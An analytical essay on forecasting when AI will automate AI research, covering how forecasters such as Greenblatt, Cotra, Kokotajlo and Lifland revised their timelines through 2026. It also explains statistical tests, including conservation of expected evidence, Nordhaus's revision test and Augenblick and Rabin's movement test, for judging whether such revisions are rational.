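At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought there was a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. By August, time horizons were doubling faster than their historical rate of about once every 210 days, but more slowly than he had thought possible. He therefore lowered his two probabilities to 15% and 45%.

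He revised his forecast roughly as a forecaster does when a milestone is overdue. Removing about 12 of the original 100 percentage points, all from before 2029, and rescaling the rest gives 15% for 2029 and 43% for 2033. His own figure for 2033 was slightly higher, at 45%. The difference fits his remark that the year's results also gave some reason to trust the time-horizon trend, which would make automation by 2033 more likely.

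A commenter asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into GPT-5, since OpenAI might have designed it to be cheap to run. But his argument also rested on how much remained to be done. For AIs to reach 80% success on month-long tasks by the start of 2028, time horizons would have to double every 96 days, and he gave that about a 25% chance. After that, he expected automating research engineering to take well over a year, and automating the rest of AI research to take another 3 to 18 months. With this much left to do, a slow start would be much harder to make up in four years than in eight.

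In spring 2026, new models and their results on easily checked software led him to reverse the August revision. He had expected AI progress to be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025, and now expected it to be a good deal faster. His "just under 30%" for the end of 2028 was for a slightly easier milestone than full automation, which he put at perhaps 26% in a footnote to his Redwood Research post. His estimate for full automation therefore rose from 15% to 26%, which almost exactly undid the August change.

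His new estimate implied a higher yearly chance than his old one, at about 10% (26% over less than three years) compared with about 7% (25% over four years). He also said he had misjudged how much longer AIs' time horizons would be on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks. Some of the change was noise, though. He wrote that his guesses were unstable and that just thinking more had lengthened his timelines in the previous week.

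The same post shows that the fixed-slip rule can give wrong dates when applied to published medians. Greenblatt's median for "AI R&D parity", the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020, was early 2031. His median for TED-AI was about three and a half years later. But if parity arrived before 2035, he expected TED-AI only about 1.75 years after it. The gap between the medians is longer because either stage could take a very long time, and because reaching parity early suggests that TED-AI will follow quickly. Adding three and a half years to a parity date before 2035 would therefore put TED-AI later than he expected.

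### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra published her forecasts for the end of the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. At the time, the longest 50% time horizon METR had reported was about five hours. Her median forecast for December was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by then, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter.

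In February, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, and later corrected the figure to 12. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in Planned Obsolescence on 5 March, Cotra called her January forecasts much too conservative. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours at the end of the year.

She explained that she had started from a rule of thumb of two doublings a year and adjusted it only slightly for faster recent progress. In her footnotes, she calculated the forecasts that other trends would have produced.

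| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026, starting from 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Rule of thumb | 6 months | 20 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Both of the faster trends were above her 80th percentile. She concluded that she would have done better to extrapolate from the previous year than from the previous seven.

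Her March revision went further than the fixed-slip rule. If she had accepted the 12-hour result and kept the pace implied by her January forecast, she would have predicted about 50 hours. Growing from 12 hours in February to 100 by the end of the year requires the 3.5-month doubling time of 2025, so she raised both the starting level and the rate of growth. The evidence for the starting level was weak. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and only 5 of its 19 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human completion times.

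In November, METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours for public models, which is much closer to Cotra's January median than to her March guess. But METR was using new, harder tasks by then, and her March guess was for tasks like the old ones. If horizons on the old tasks had kept doubling every four months after February, they would have reached around 60 hours by November. The January forecast was to be scored on whatever METR reported, so it did well, but the March guess is hard to score. Her median revenue forecast of $110 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December looks too low, because OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion by July.

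Cotra had more than quadrupled her forecast for time horizons, but she left the chance of automating AI research by the end of the year at 10%. Other forecasters had told her in January that this seemed a bit high, and she now thought it was about right again. She still expected research judgement and creativity to hold AI back, but she no longer knew of a solid trend that ruled out automation soon.

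### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Greenblatt pointed out in a Redwood Research post that the company had worded the prediction in several ways. Anthropic wrote "we expect" in a blog post, but in its formal submission it wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027. Both drew on an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote only that such systems could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer.

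These wordings could mean anything from a small chance to a probability well over 50%. Greenblatt assumed about 50%, and warned that if this was right, one failure shouldn't count heavily against the company's judgement.

Amodei later moved his dates without announcing a revision. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. In February, he told Patel (2026) in *We are near the end of the exponential* that it would come within one to three years and was nearly certain by 2035. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if AI kept improving at its established rate for another year or two.

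Counted from the date of each statement, the early end of his range moved from late 2026 to about mid-2027. "As little as" gives a lower limit without a probability, so nobody can tell whether his median also moved. He also didn't say in these statements what had come late. An outsider therefore can't identify a rule behind the change, or show that he changed his mind at all.

Anthropic's only dated intermediate prediction was about code. In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Greenblatt thought the 90% prediction had not come true on time, but considered it a poor indicator anyway. When AI was probably already writing most of their code, Anthropic's staff reported that it was making them only 20% to 40% faster.

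In early December 2026 the main prediction was still open, and Anthropic had not announced a system that matched it. Greenblatt read "early 2027" as the first four months of the year, and proposed calling the prediction false if AIs clearly fell short at the start of July. Judging by the evidence METR and the AI Futures Project published in the autumn, the prediction will probably fail, but by much less than most forecasters expected in 2025.

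### Goals and forecasts

OpenAI's best-known dates are goals. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, called them internal goals and said the company might be quite wrong about the dates.

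A forecaster would give a median date, but a manager may set a goal that the team has only a 30% chance of meeting, because an ambitious date makes people work harder and choose priorities. Setting the goal also affects when the milestone is reached, since the company moves people and computing power to meet it. Altman called these two goals the core of OpenAI's research programme. Meeting a goal can therefore show that the company concentrated on one milestone, while giving less evidence of progress elsewhere.

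A company usually judges for itself whether it has met its goal. Suppose it has a 40% chance of meeting a goal if AI progress is on schedule and a 10% chance if progress is slow. Success is then four times as likely if progress is on schedule as if it is slow, while failure is only 1.5 times as likely if progress is slow as if it is on schedule. If the company also declares success in half the cases where a strict judge would not, it has a 70% chance of declaring success if progress is on schedule and a 55% chance if it is slow. The likelihood ratio for a declared success falls from 4 to about 1.3, so an outsider learns very little from the announcement.

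### What OpenAI declared in September 2026

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal, an AI research intern, "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman repeated the announcement at a conference later that month (Constantin, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, 2026).

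*OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had already described the intern in March as handling tasks that would take a person a few days, so OpenAI did not invent the definition to fit the result. But the definition sets no required success rate and no limit on human help. OpenAI reported that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In October its AIs finished only 35% of tasks of that length without help. The intern therefore did not meet a standard of 50% success without help on half-day tasks, let alone on tasks of several days.

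The company also reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, this measures how much work people hand to AIs, and doesn't mean that the AIs could replace three researchers for each one employed. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' work, and people still chose which ideas to pursue.

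OpenAI kept March 2028 as the date for its second goal. Both slip rules leave that date unchanged if the first goal was met on time, since there was no delay to carry forward. If the strict standard is right, the first goal was still overdue in October, and the second should move later. The second goal's date is also hard to infer from the first's, because the second goal depends on planning and judgement that the intern does not need.

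### Delays that companies choose

Amodei argued in September that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wanted companies to slow down enough to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), he said at the end of November that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards.

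If that model is late, the delay is not evidence that AI is harder to build than forecasters thought. Someone whose forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown should leave the pace unchanged and account for the six weeks separately, rather than apply the proportional-slip rule. But the deliberate delay can explain only about six weeks of lateness, so it will explain very little of the miss if Anthropic has no powerful AI by the end of 2027.

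The effect on later milestones could be smaller than six weeks, because a company can use its computing power for other work. OpenAI gave an example from August, when it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power allocated to their training experiments fell by 59%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. Some of the work on those other models may have been just as useful for later milestones.

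### Greenblatt's milestones for Anthropic's prediction

Forecasters can also say in advance how they would respond to new evidence. Greenblatt did this for Anthropic's prediction in late 2025. He gave powerful AI a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027, then worked out what would have to happen before then for Anthropic to be right.

He started with AI 2027, where he judged that AI reached the required level in September 2027. He wanted a path that reached it in March 2027, and he thought the real world was about four months behind the scenario in October 2025. He therefore had to fit 27 months of the scenario into 17 months, or about 60% of the time. He made progress speed up along the way and adjusted some of the numbers by judgement.

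| Date | How much faster AI makes research engineers | What AIs can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Usually finish tasks of about an hour and a half |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually finish tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually finish tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Usually finish tasks that take many months |
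| December 2026 | – | Do virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | Do virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | – | Meet the definition of powerful AI |

Greenblatt himself expected the situation in December 2026 to look like the one described in the March 2026 row. The two paths separated quickly, so the evidence would favour one of them long before the predicted date.

He also wrote down how he would revise his forecasts. If 2026 went as he expected, he would move his timelines slightly later. If the June milestones arrived on time, he would give full automation of AI research a 20% chance by the end of April 2027 and move his median date for it earlier, to around mid-2029. Even then, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 only from 6% to 15%, because he thought the later steps on the path were harder. If progress fell between the two paths, he would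 shorten his timelines, and he thought Anthropic should probably lengthen its own.

The outcome was roughly the in-between case. Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (April 2026) put the speed-up for engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times. That was below the 1.8 times on Anthropic's path for March, but he had not expected it to reach 1.75 until December. He had already shortened his timelines by April, as he had said he would.

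Estimates differ on whether the speed-up had reached three times by June. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated that this implied researchers were more than twice as productive, if the code was as good as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, but also reported a March poll of 130 research staff in which the median answer was about four times. Greenblatt's condition also required AIs to succeed at most multi-week tasks inside the company, and OpenAI's figures for much shorter tasks suggest that they were far from doing so.

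### If a fourfold productivity gain were real

When Anthropic first reported a fourfold gain in April 2026, Greenblatt doubted it but said how he would react if he came to believe it. His Redwood Research post counted a gain as fourfold only if AI helped as much as making every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. He estimated the gain at 1.55 times.

| Milestone | Median wait in April 2026 | Median wait if the fourfold gain were real |
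|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | 4 years | 1.3 years |
| AI R&D parity | 5 years | 2.5 years |

Both dates would move about two and a half years earlier, and the gap between them would hardly change, as under the fixed-slip rule. He said he would mainly conclude that AI was further along than he had realised, and only secondarily that it would progress faster. Under his formula, a fourfold gain makes overall progress 1.75 times as fast as it would be without AI, while a 1.55-fold gain makes it about 1.18 times as fast. That difference in pace alone would shorten a four-year wait only to about 2.7 years.

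He thought the dispute was unusually easy to settle, because people on both sides should respond to the same measurement. He would move his dates earlier if the gain turned out to be higher than he thought, and he guessed that some people at Anthropic would move theirs later if it turned out to be lower than they thought.

The commitment became relevant in November, when the AI Futures Project inferred from METR's assessment that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Greenblatt's formula, applied in reverse, converts that to a labour gain of about 3.7 times, close to his condition. If Tadepalli is right that faster growth in experimental computing power explains much of the acceleration, the factor of 1.4 implies a gain of only about 2.3 times. A gain of 3.7 would also be less surprising in November than in April, because Greenblatt already expected AI to become more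 useful in those seven months. His stated update is therefore an upper limit on how far he should revise his forecast.

### The Mathematical Olympiad forecasts

Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, used the International Mathematical Olympiad to test a broader disagreement. Christiano expected AI to advance fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps more likely. In early 2022 they published forecasts in which Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests through 2025.

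AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, though Cotra noted on Planned Obsolescence that they all failed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. A gold medal was at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's. If Yudkowsky's figure was exactly 16%, someone who had trusted the two men equally should have moved to about 67% in favour of his view. Failure to win gold would have been only 1.1 times as likely on Christiano's forecast as on Yudkowsky's.

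Both men had publicly given numbers that showed they thought gold unlikely, so Christiano could not later say that he had expected the result, and Yudkowsky's supporters could not fairly call it decisive. The result was also weak evidence of sudden jumps, because smooth but faster progress could have produced it too.

### Surprises that a commitment leaves out

The public challenge that prompted the forecasts required the AI to be open-source before the contest, so a capable AI could fail on a technicality. Yudkowsky noticed this before the forecasts came due and made his forecast about the capability instead.

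Greenblatt planned for faster and slower progress, but not for progress that was much faster on one kind of task than on the rest. On Anthropic's aggressive path, AIs would not usually complete huge, easily checked software projects, such as rewriting a compiler from scratch, until October or November 2026. By March of that year, AIs had already written a C compiler almost without help. This kind of work was more than half a year ahead of the path, while AIs' general usefulness to engineers was behind it.

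## Whether forecast revisions can be predicted in advance

Between February 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI later four times in a row. After the second move, an observer might have guessed that a third was coming. If Kokotajlo could have guessed it too, he should have made the whole change at once, because expecting to be persuaded of something next month is already a reason to believe it.

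### Conservation of expected evidence

Suppose a forecaster is about to learn whether E happens, where E is some piece of evidence about a hypothesis H. Probability theory requires that:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

The right-hand side is the average of the two probabilities the forecaster might hold after the news, weighted by how likely each is, so today's probability must equal that average. This rule is known as conservation of expected evidence, and mathematicians call a sequence that obeys it a martingale.

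The rule allows a forecaster to predict the likely direction of a revision, but the average expected revision must be zero. For example, a forecaster might give an Automated Coder (AC) a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and think there is a 70% chance that the next models will be impressive. If impressive models would raise the AC forecast to 49%, unimpressive ones must lower it to 19%, since 0.7 × 49% + 0.3 × 19% is 40%. The forecaster will probably revise upwards by 9 percentage points, but the less likely downward revision is 21 points, so the two balance on average.

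In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) applied the rule to fear of an AI catastrophe. He noticed that many people became much more worried whenever a company released a better model. That makes sense if the improvement surprised them, but anyone who already expected AI to improve should have been worried in advance. Carlsmith had made the same mistake, and he blamed it on the gap between what people accept in the abstract and what feels real. For example, young men who go to war may know that some of their friends will die and still be shocked when it happens.

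He also pointed out that the rule limits how far a probability can be expected to climb. People should see at most a 50% chance that their probability will later double, and at most a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. For example, if someone at 5% saw a 60% chance of reaching 10%, those cases alone would contribute six percentage points to the average of their possible future probabilities, which has to be 5%. A person who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 should therefore be at least 75% sure of never reaching 20%. Many people with low probabilities have probably never considered whether they are that sure.

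Carlsmith thought people should generally expect new evidence to move them towards the truth, so someone who thinks an event unlikely should be suspicious if they keep raising its probability. Commenters gave two counterexamples. Someone looking for a waterfall loses confidence with every mile that passes without one, and if the waterfall is at the very end, all those revisions were in the wrong direction. Someone who thinks AI progress might stall before AGI should raise their probability of AGI every year that it doesn't stall. Their estimate then rises year after year, but falls sharply if progress does stall. Carlsmith allowed for cases like the second, but his limits on the size of the rise still apply.

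The same logic limits how often a probability is likely to swing back and forth. A commenter calculated the chance that a coherent person's probability would rise from 20% to 30% and fall back ten times. Each rise is at most two-thirds likely and each fall at most seven-eighths likely, so the chance of all ten cycles is less than half a percent.

### Why medians can drift

Most published timelines are median dates, and conservation of expected evidence doesn't apply to medians. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance in 2050, and will soon learn which date is right.

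| | Now | If the answer is 2030 (60% likely) | If the answer is 2050 (40% likely) | Average after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of AGI by the end of 2030 | 60% | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Mean date | 2038 | 2030 | 2050 | 2038 |
| Median date | 2030 | 2030 | 2050 | 2038 |

The median can stay the same or move 20 years later, but it can't move earlier. Knowing this in advance doesn't mean the forecaster made a mistake.

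Timelines usually have a long right-hand tail, so their medians tend to drift later. When a milestone arrives, the median becomes the actual date, and the average of the possible actual dates is the original mean. On the invented curve, which has a median of January 2030 and a mean of July 2031, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's median should therefore end up a year and a half later on average. Much of that drift happens while the milestone is overdue. In the first year on that curve, the milestone's absence moves the median only about two months later, so it can't explain a two-year jump.

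Anyone who wants to check a forecaster's revisions should therefore prefer the probability that an event happens by a fixed date, such as AGI by the end of 2030. The mean arrival date also works if the forecaster assigns no probability to the event never happening.

### Nordhaus's test

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a simple check for people who repeatedly forecast the same event. Call the forecast at time t fₜ, and each revision rₜ = fₜ − fₜ₋₁. The checker then fits a line that predicts each revision from the one before:

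rₜ = a + b × rₜ₋₁ + error

If the forecaster uses all the information in their own past forecasts, b is zero. A positive b means they react too slowly. With b = 0.5, a revision of one year tends to lead to another of six months, then three months, and so on. These add up to two years, so the forecaster should have moved two years at the start. A negative b means they tend to revise too far and then reverse.

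Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, ran 51 such tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found that successive revisions were positively correlated in 50. The tests were probably not independent, since one oil shock could affect many forecasts, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. Nordhaus's 1985 working paper explained that studying revisions to forecasts of a single event can detect slow reactions better than comparing forecasts of different events.

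Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) earlier examined about 1,200 revisions made between 1978 and 1982. They found that forecasters absorbed shocks slowly, which is consistent with a dislike of large, sudden changes that might look inconsistent. They also found possible signs that forecasters moved towards a consensus. AI forecasters could easily acquire both habits, because newspapers report a changed date as a retreat and most of the well-known forecasters talk to one another. Carlsmith advised ignoring consistency with one's past views and just saying "oops" if they were wrong.

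### Movement and uncertainty

A second test works on probabilities and doesn't require the checker to know what the forecaster learned. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, started from the idea that people who change their minds a lot should, on average, end up more certain. They measured movement by adding up the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a coherent forecaster:

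Expected sum of (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)² = expected fall in p(1 − p)

For a single revision from p to p′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). The first factor is known before the news, and the second averages zero by conservation of expected evidence, so expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

Suppose a forecaster's probability that AC will arrive by the end of 2028 goes from 0.5 to 0.3, then to 0.6 and back to 0.5.

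| Probability | Change | Change squared | Uncertainty, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | – | – | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | +0.3 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The forecaster revised the forecast three times, for a total movement of 0.14, but ended exactly as uncertain as they started. This looks like overreaction.

But a perfectly rational person will often have a path like this. In an example from the 2019 version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin imagine someone who is about to watch two tosses of a fair coin and gives two heads a 25% probability. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and movement is 0.0625. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100%, so movement is 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75, but half of the time the movement is far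 above that average.

A single path is therefore conclusive only if it is extreme. For a question that starts at 50% and eventually gets an answer, total movement has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 5. Augenblick and Rabin proved that this cutoff could be lower, and their numerical work suggested that the true one is about 1.3. The path in the table would need about nine times as much movement to reach 1.3. A single path can't show that a forecaster moved too little, because some kinds of evidence do arrive in tiny steps.

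Chance fluctuations matter less when averaged over many questions. Augenblick and Rabin advised using their main test only when the data contain total movement of at least 3, which would take 22 paths like the one in the table. They applied it to forecasts that more than 3,000 people made about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. Those whose probabilities moved a lot on one question also tended to show large movements on others, so the excess was partly a habit of particular forecasters.

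That seems to contradict Nordhaus, whose forecasters revised their forecasts too slowly. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) offers a way to reconcile the two findings. In an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. An AI forecaster with the same tendencies would overreact to each new model's benchmark scores and underreact to a trend that had held for years.

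Frequent revisions aren't a bad sign in themselves. Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* uses the same mathematics to show that a probability starting at 50% and moving one percentage point at a time takes 2,500 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%. Over ten years, that is four or five steps a week. A critic replied that the number depends on how evidence arrives. If the only evidence is whether the event has happened, and the event is equally likely at any time in the ten years, the probability falls by about a tenth of a percentage point in a typical week. Kwa and the critic agreed that both patterns can be rational.

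Neither test suits the figures that AI forecasters usually publish. Nordhaus's test works best on means. Augenblick and Rabin showed that no sequence of expected dates, however erratic, is suspicious by itself, because dates have no natural scale. A 20-year revision is unremarkable if the forecaster's original distribution had a standard deviation of 30 years, but had at most a 1 in 16 chance if the standard deviation was five years. Anyone checking the revisions therefore needs the whole distribution, which the older records seldom include.

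### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians

The AI Futures Project has published a history of both men's median dates for AGI. The last row of the table applies the shift of about a year and a half that the project announced in April 2026.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
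| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Their revised dates for AC in April and August, and for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in November, don't belong in this series because those are for different milestones. Kokotajlo's 2027 date for SAR is more than three years earlier than his December 2030 date for AGI, but part of that gap exists because SAR is an easier milestone. In November the group gave AGI, which it called TED-AI, a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

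The AGI medians moved in long runs. Up to April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier once. Lifland moved his earlier five times, then later twice, then earlier once, not counting the tiny difference between his last two forecasts of 2035.

These runs could be due to chance. If every revision were equally likely to go either way, a series like Kokotajlo's would change direction at most twice 14% of the time, and one like Lifland's 23% of the time. The sizes of the revisions are also inconclusive. In Kokotajlo's series, the correlation between each revision and the next is about 0.7, but it falls to 0.3 without the 2018 forecast. That forecast, a median of around 2070, is Lifland's later guess based on the 30% chance Kokotajlo had given of human-level AI by 2040.

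### What could have caused the runs

Changing definitions probably explain part of Kokotajlo's first run. The 20-year drop during 2020 coincided with his switch to forecasting a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said Kokotajlo's date of 2027 was for AGI and his median for superintelligence may have been 2030. Lifland's 2021 figure was for transformative AI. Both men's definitions were more stable from 2024 onwards, but their medians still moved in runs.

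A run can also come from learning a single fact gradually. In the shared-pace model, if every interval really takes 1.5 times as long as planned, the forecaster's estimate of that ratio rises from 1.30 after one milestone to 1.43 after four. The forecaster updates correctly each time, even though every revision is in the same direction. Before the first milestone, they could not have known whether the revisions would be towards later or earlier dates. In hindsight, rational learning about something that changes slowly can look like a failure to learn. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay made a similar point about financial markets, citing research by the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson on interest-rate forecasts that seem to move predictably.

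A checker could rule out this explanation by looking at many forecasts of unrelated quantities. Some forecasters would start too high and others too low, so the correlation would disappear if they were all updating correctly. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) looked at pooling revisions across events, which lets a checker run Nordhaus's test with only a few forecasts of each event. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's series are both about the same event, so pooling them helps much less.

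Kokotajlo's and Lifland's series of forecasts are also not independent. The two men began working together on AI 2027 in early 2024. Kokotajlo said that he moved his forecast to 2028 in February 2025 mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing. Lifland revised his own forecast later that year partly as a result of correcting the group's old model and building its new one. If the correlation between their revisions is 0.8, the two series contain as much information as 1.1 independent ones.

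Forecasters also influenced each other informally. In 2024, Lifland moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035. He couldn't fully remember why, but thought it was at least partly from spending time with people who had shorter timelines. A participant in the online debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?* said that his median time to superintelligence was decades when he had been talking to some colleagues and single-digit years when he had been talking to others, including Kokotajlo. Hearing good arguments is a reason to update, but a forecaster who knows which colleagues they will meet next month can partly predict their next revision.

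Lifland's first run is the best evidence of underreaction. His median moved 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025, in five steps. He had been discounting short timelines because he thought people who believed in them were more likely to enter the field. In July 2022 he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and he moved his median ten years earlier, then another twelve by January 2024. If he was gradually dropping the old discount, he could have dropped it sooner. Todd's habit of forecasting halfway between an old trend and a new one would also create a run if applied at every revision, because each revision would close only half the remaining gap. But GPT-4 and other surprises also came between Lifland's revisions, and there is no record of what he would have predicted for them.

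The two men's reversal in 2025 makes a permanent bias towards later or earlier dates less likely. It doesn't rule out slow reactions, since forecasters who react slowly to evidence in either direction would also make long runs of revisions the same way, with occasional reversals.

### Whether people update more readily towards short timelines

In July 2025, a few weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5, Greenblatt worried that he had reacted too slowly when several new models fell short of the very rapid progress he had thought possible. He suspected that he was still relying on "cached beliefs" when the results should have made him less confident in short timelines. He planned to reconsider two to six weeks after GPT-5 came out, and lowered his probabilities in August.

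He also noticed that slow progress is harder to detect than fast progress. His median forecast for GPT-5's time horizon was 2.75 hours. A result above six hours would have been a clear sign of fast progress, but METR's measurements were barely precise enough to distinguish two hours from three. A commenter pointed out that people can also infer a slowdown that isn't happening. In mid-2022, some took the lack of a mass-market chatbot as a sign that language models had stalled, and ChatGPT came out a few months later.

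Tadepalli made a broader accusation in November 2026, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. He wrote that "people are updating too quickly" and called their updates "suspiciously asymmetric". Some had posted that the results made them feel physically ill. He argued that people revise their forecasts much more when evidence points to short timelines than when it points to long ones. For example, Google DeepMind's finding of no significant acceleration did not lead to comparable revisions towards later dates.

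A coherent forecaster's revisions should show some asymmetry. Suppose a typical month has a 90% chance of bringing no major news, which would lower someone's probability of AGI by 2030 by half a percentage point, and a 10% chance of bringing a breakthrough, which would raise it by 4.5 points. These changes cancel out on average, but only the breakthroughs are dramatic enough for people to post about. A result as surprising as METR's, which had less than a 4% chance under Kokotajlo's August forecast, can justify a large revision. If it would raise someone's probability of SAR by the end of 2027 from 25% to 60%, the other possible results should, on average, lower it only to about 23.5%.

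Making the large revisions but skipping the small ones would be a mistake. In the monthly example, the probability of a forecaster who did this would rise by 0.45 points a month on average. After two years it would be about 11 points too high, even though the forecaster had reacted correctly to every breakthrough.

Four days before Tadepalli's post, Mowshowitz had suggested another explanation, that many people were making up for earlier failures to update. He asked what they had expected METR to find inside Anthropic, given what the company was already saying about its pace. He also worried that some were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Todd's scoring of the previous 18 months supports his first point. Almost everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected too little progress, so most of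 their revisions should be toward earlier dates.

Tadepalli's charge and Mowshowitz's explanation can both be true, since someone may have ignored the trend for a year and then overreacted to one alarming report. The research on weak and strong evidence suggests that whether people revised their timelines too much or too little depends on how informative METR's assessment was. If it was strong evidence, most people probably still revised too little, but if AI's share of the acceleration is as uncertain as Tadepalli thinks, they may well have revised too much.

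The charge does not fit the AI Futures Project well. The group spent most of 2025 moving its dates later, and it gave its April 2026 update the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" But its revisions differed in speed. Kokotajlo took nearly a year to move his AGI median from 2027 to the end of 2030, whereas the group published its November revision five days after METR's assessment. This could mean that the group accepts evidence for short timelines more readily, or that METR's assessment was a single event while the disappointments of 2025 accumulated slowly.

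Forecasters could make the charge testable by publishing every month their probability that a fixed milestone will be reached by a fixed date, even when nothing seems to have happened. Before a major assessment, they could also write down how much they would revise their forecast if it found rapid acceleration, and how much if it found none. If the average of those planned revisions, weighted by the probability of each finding, isn't zero, the forecaster has found a bias before the news arrives.
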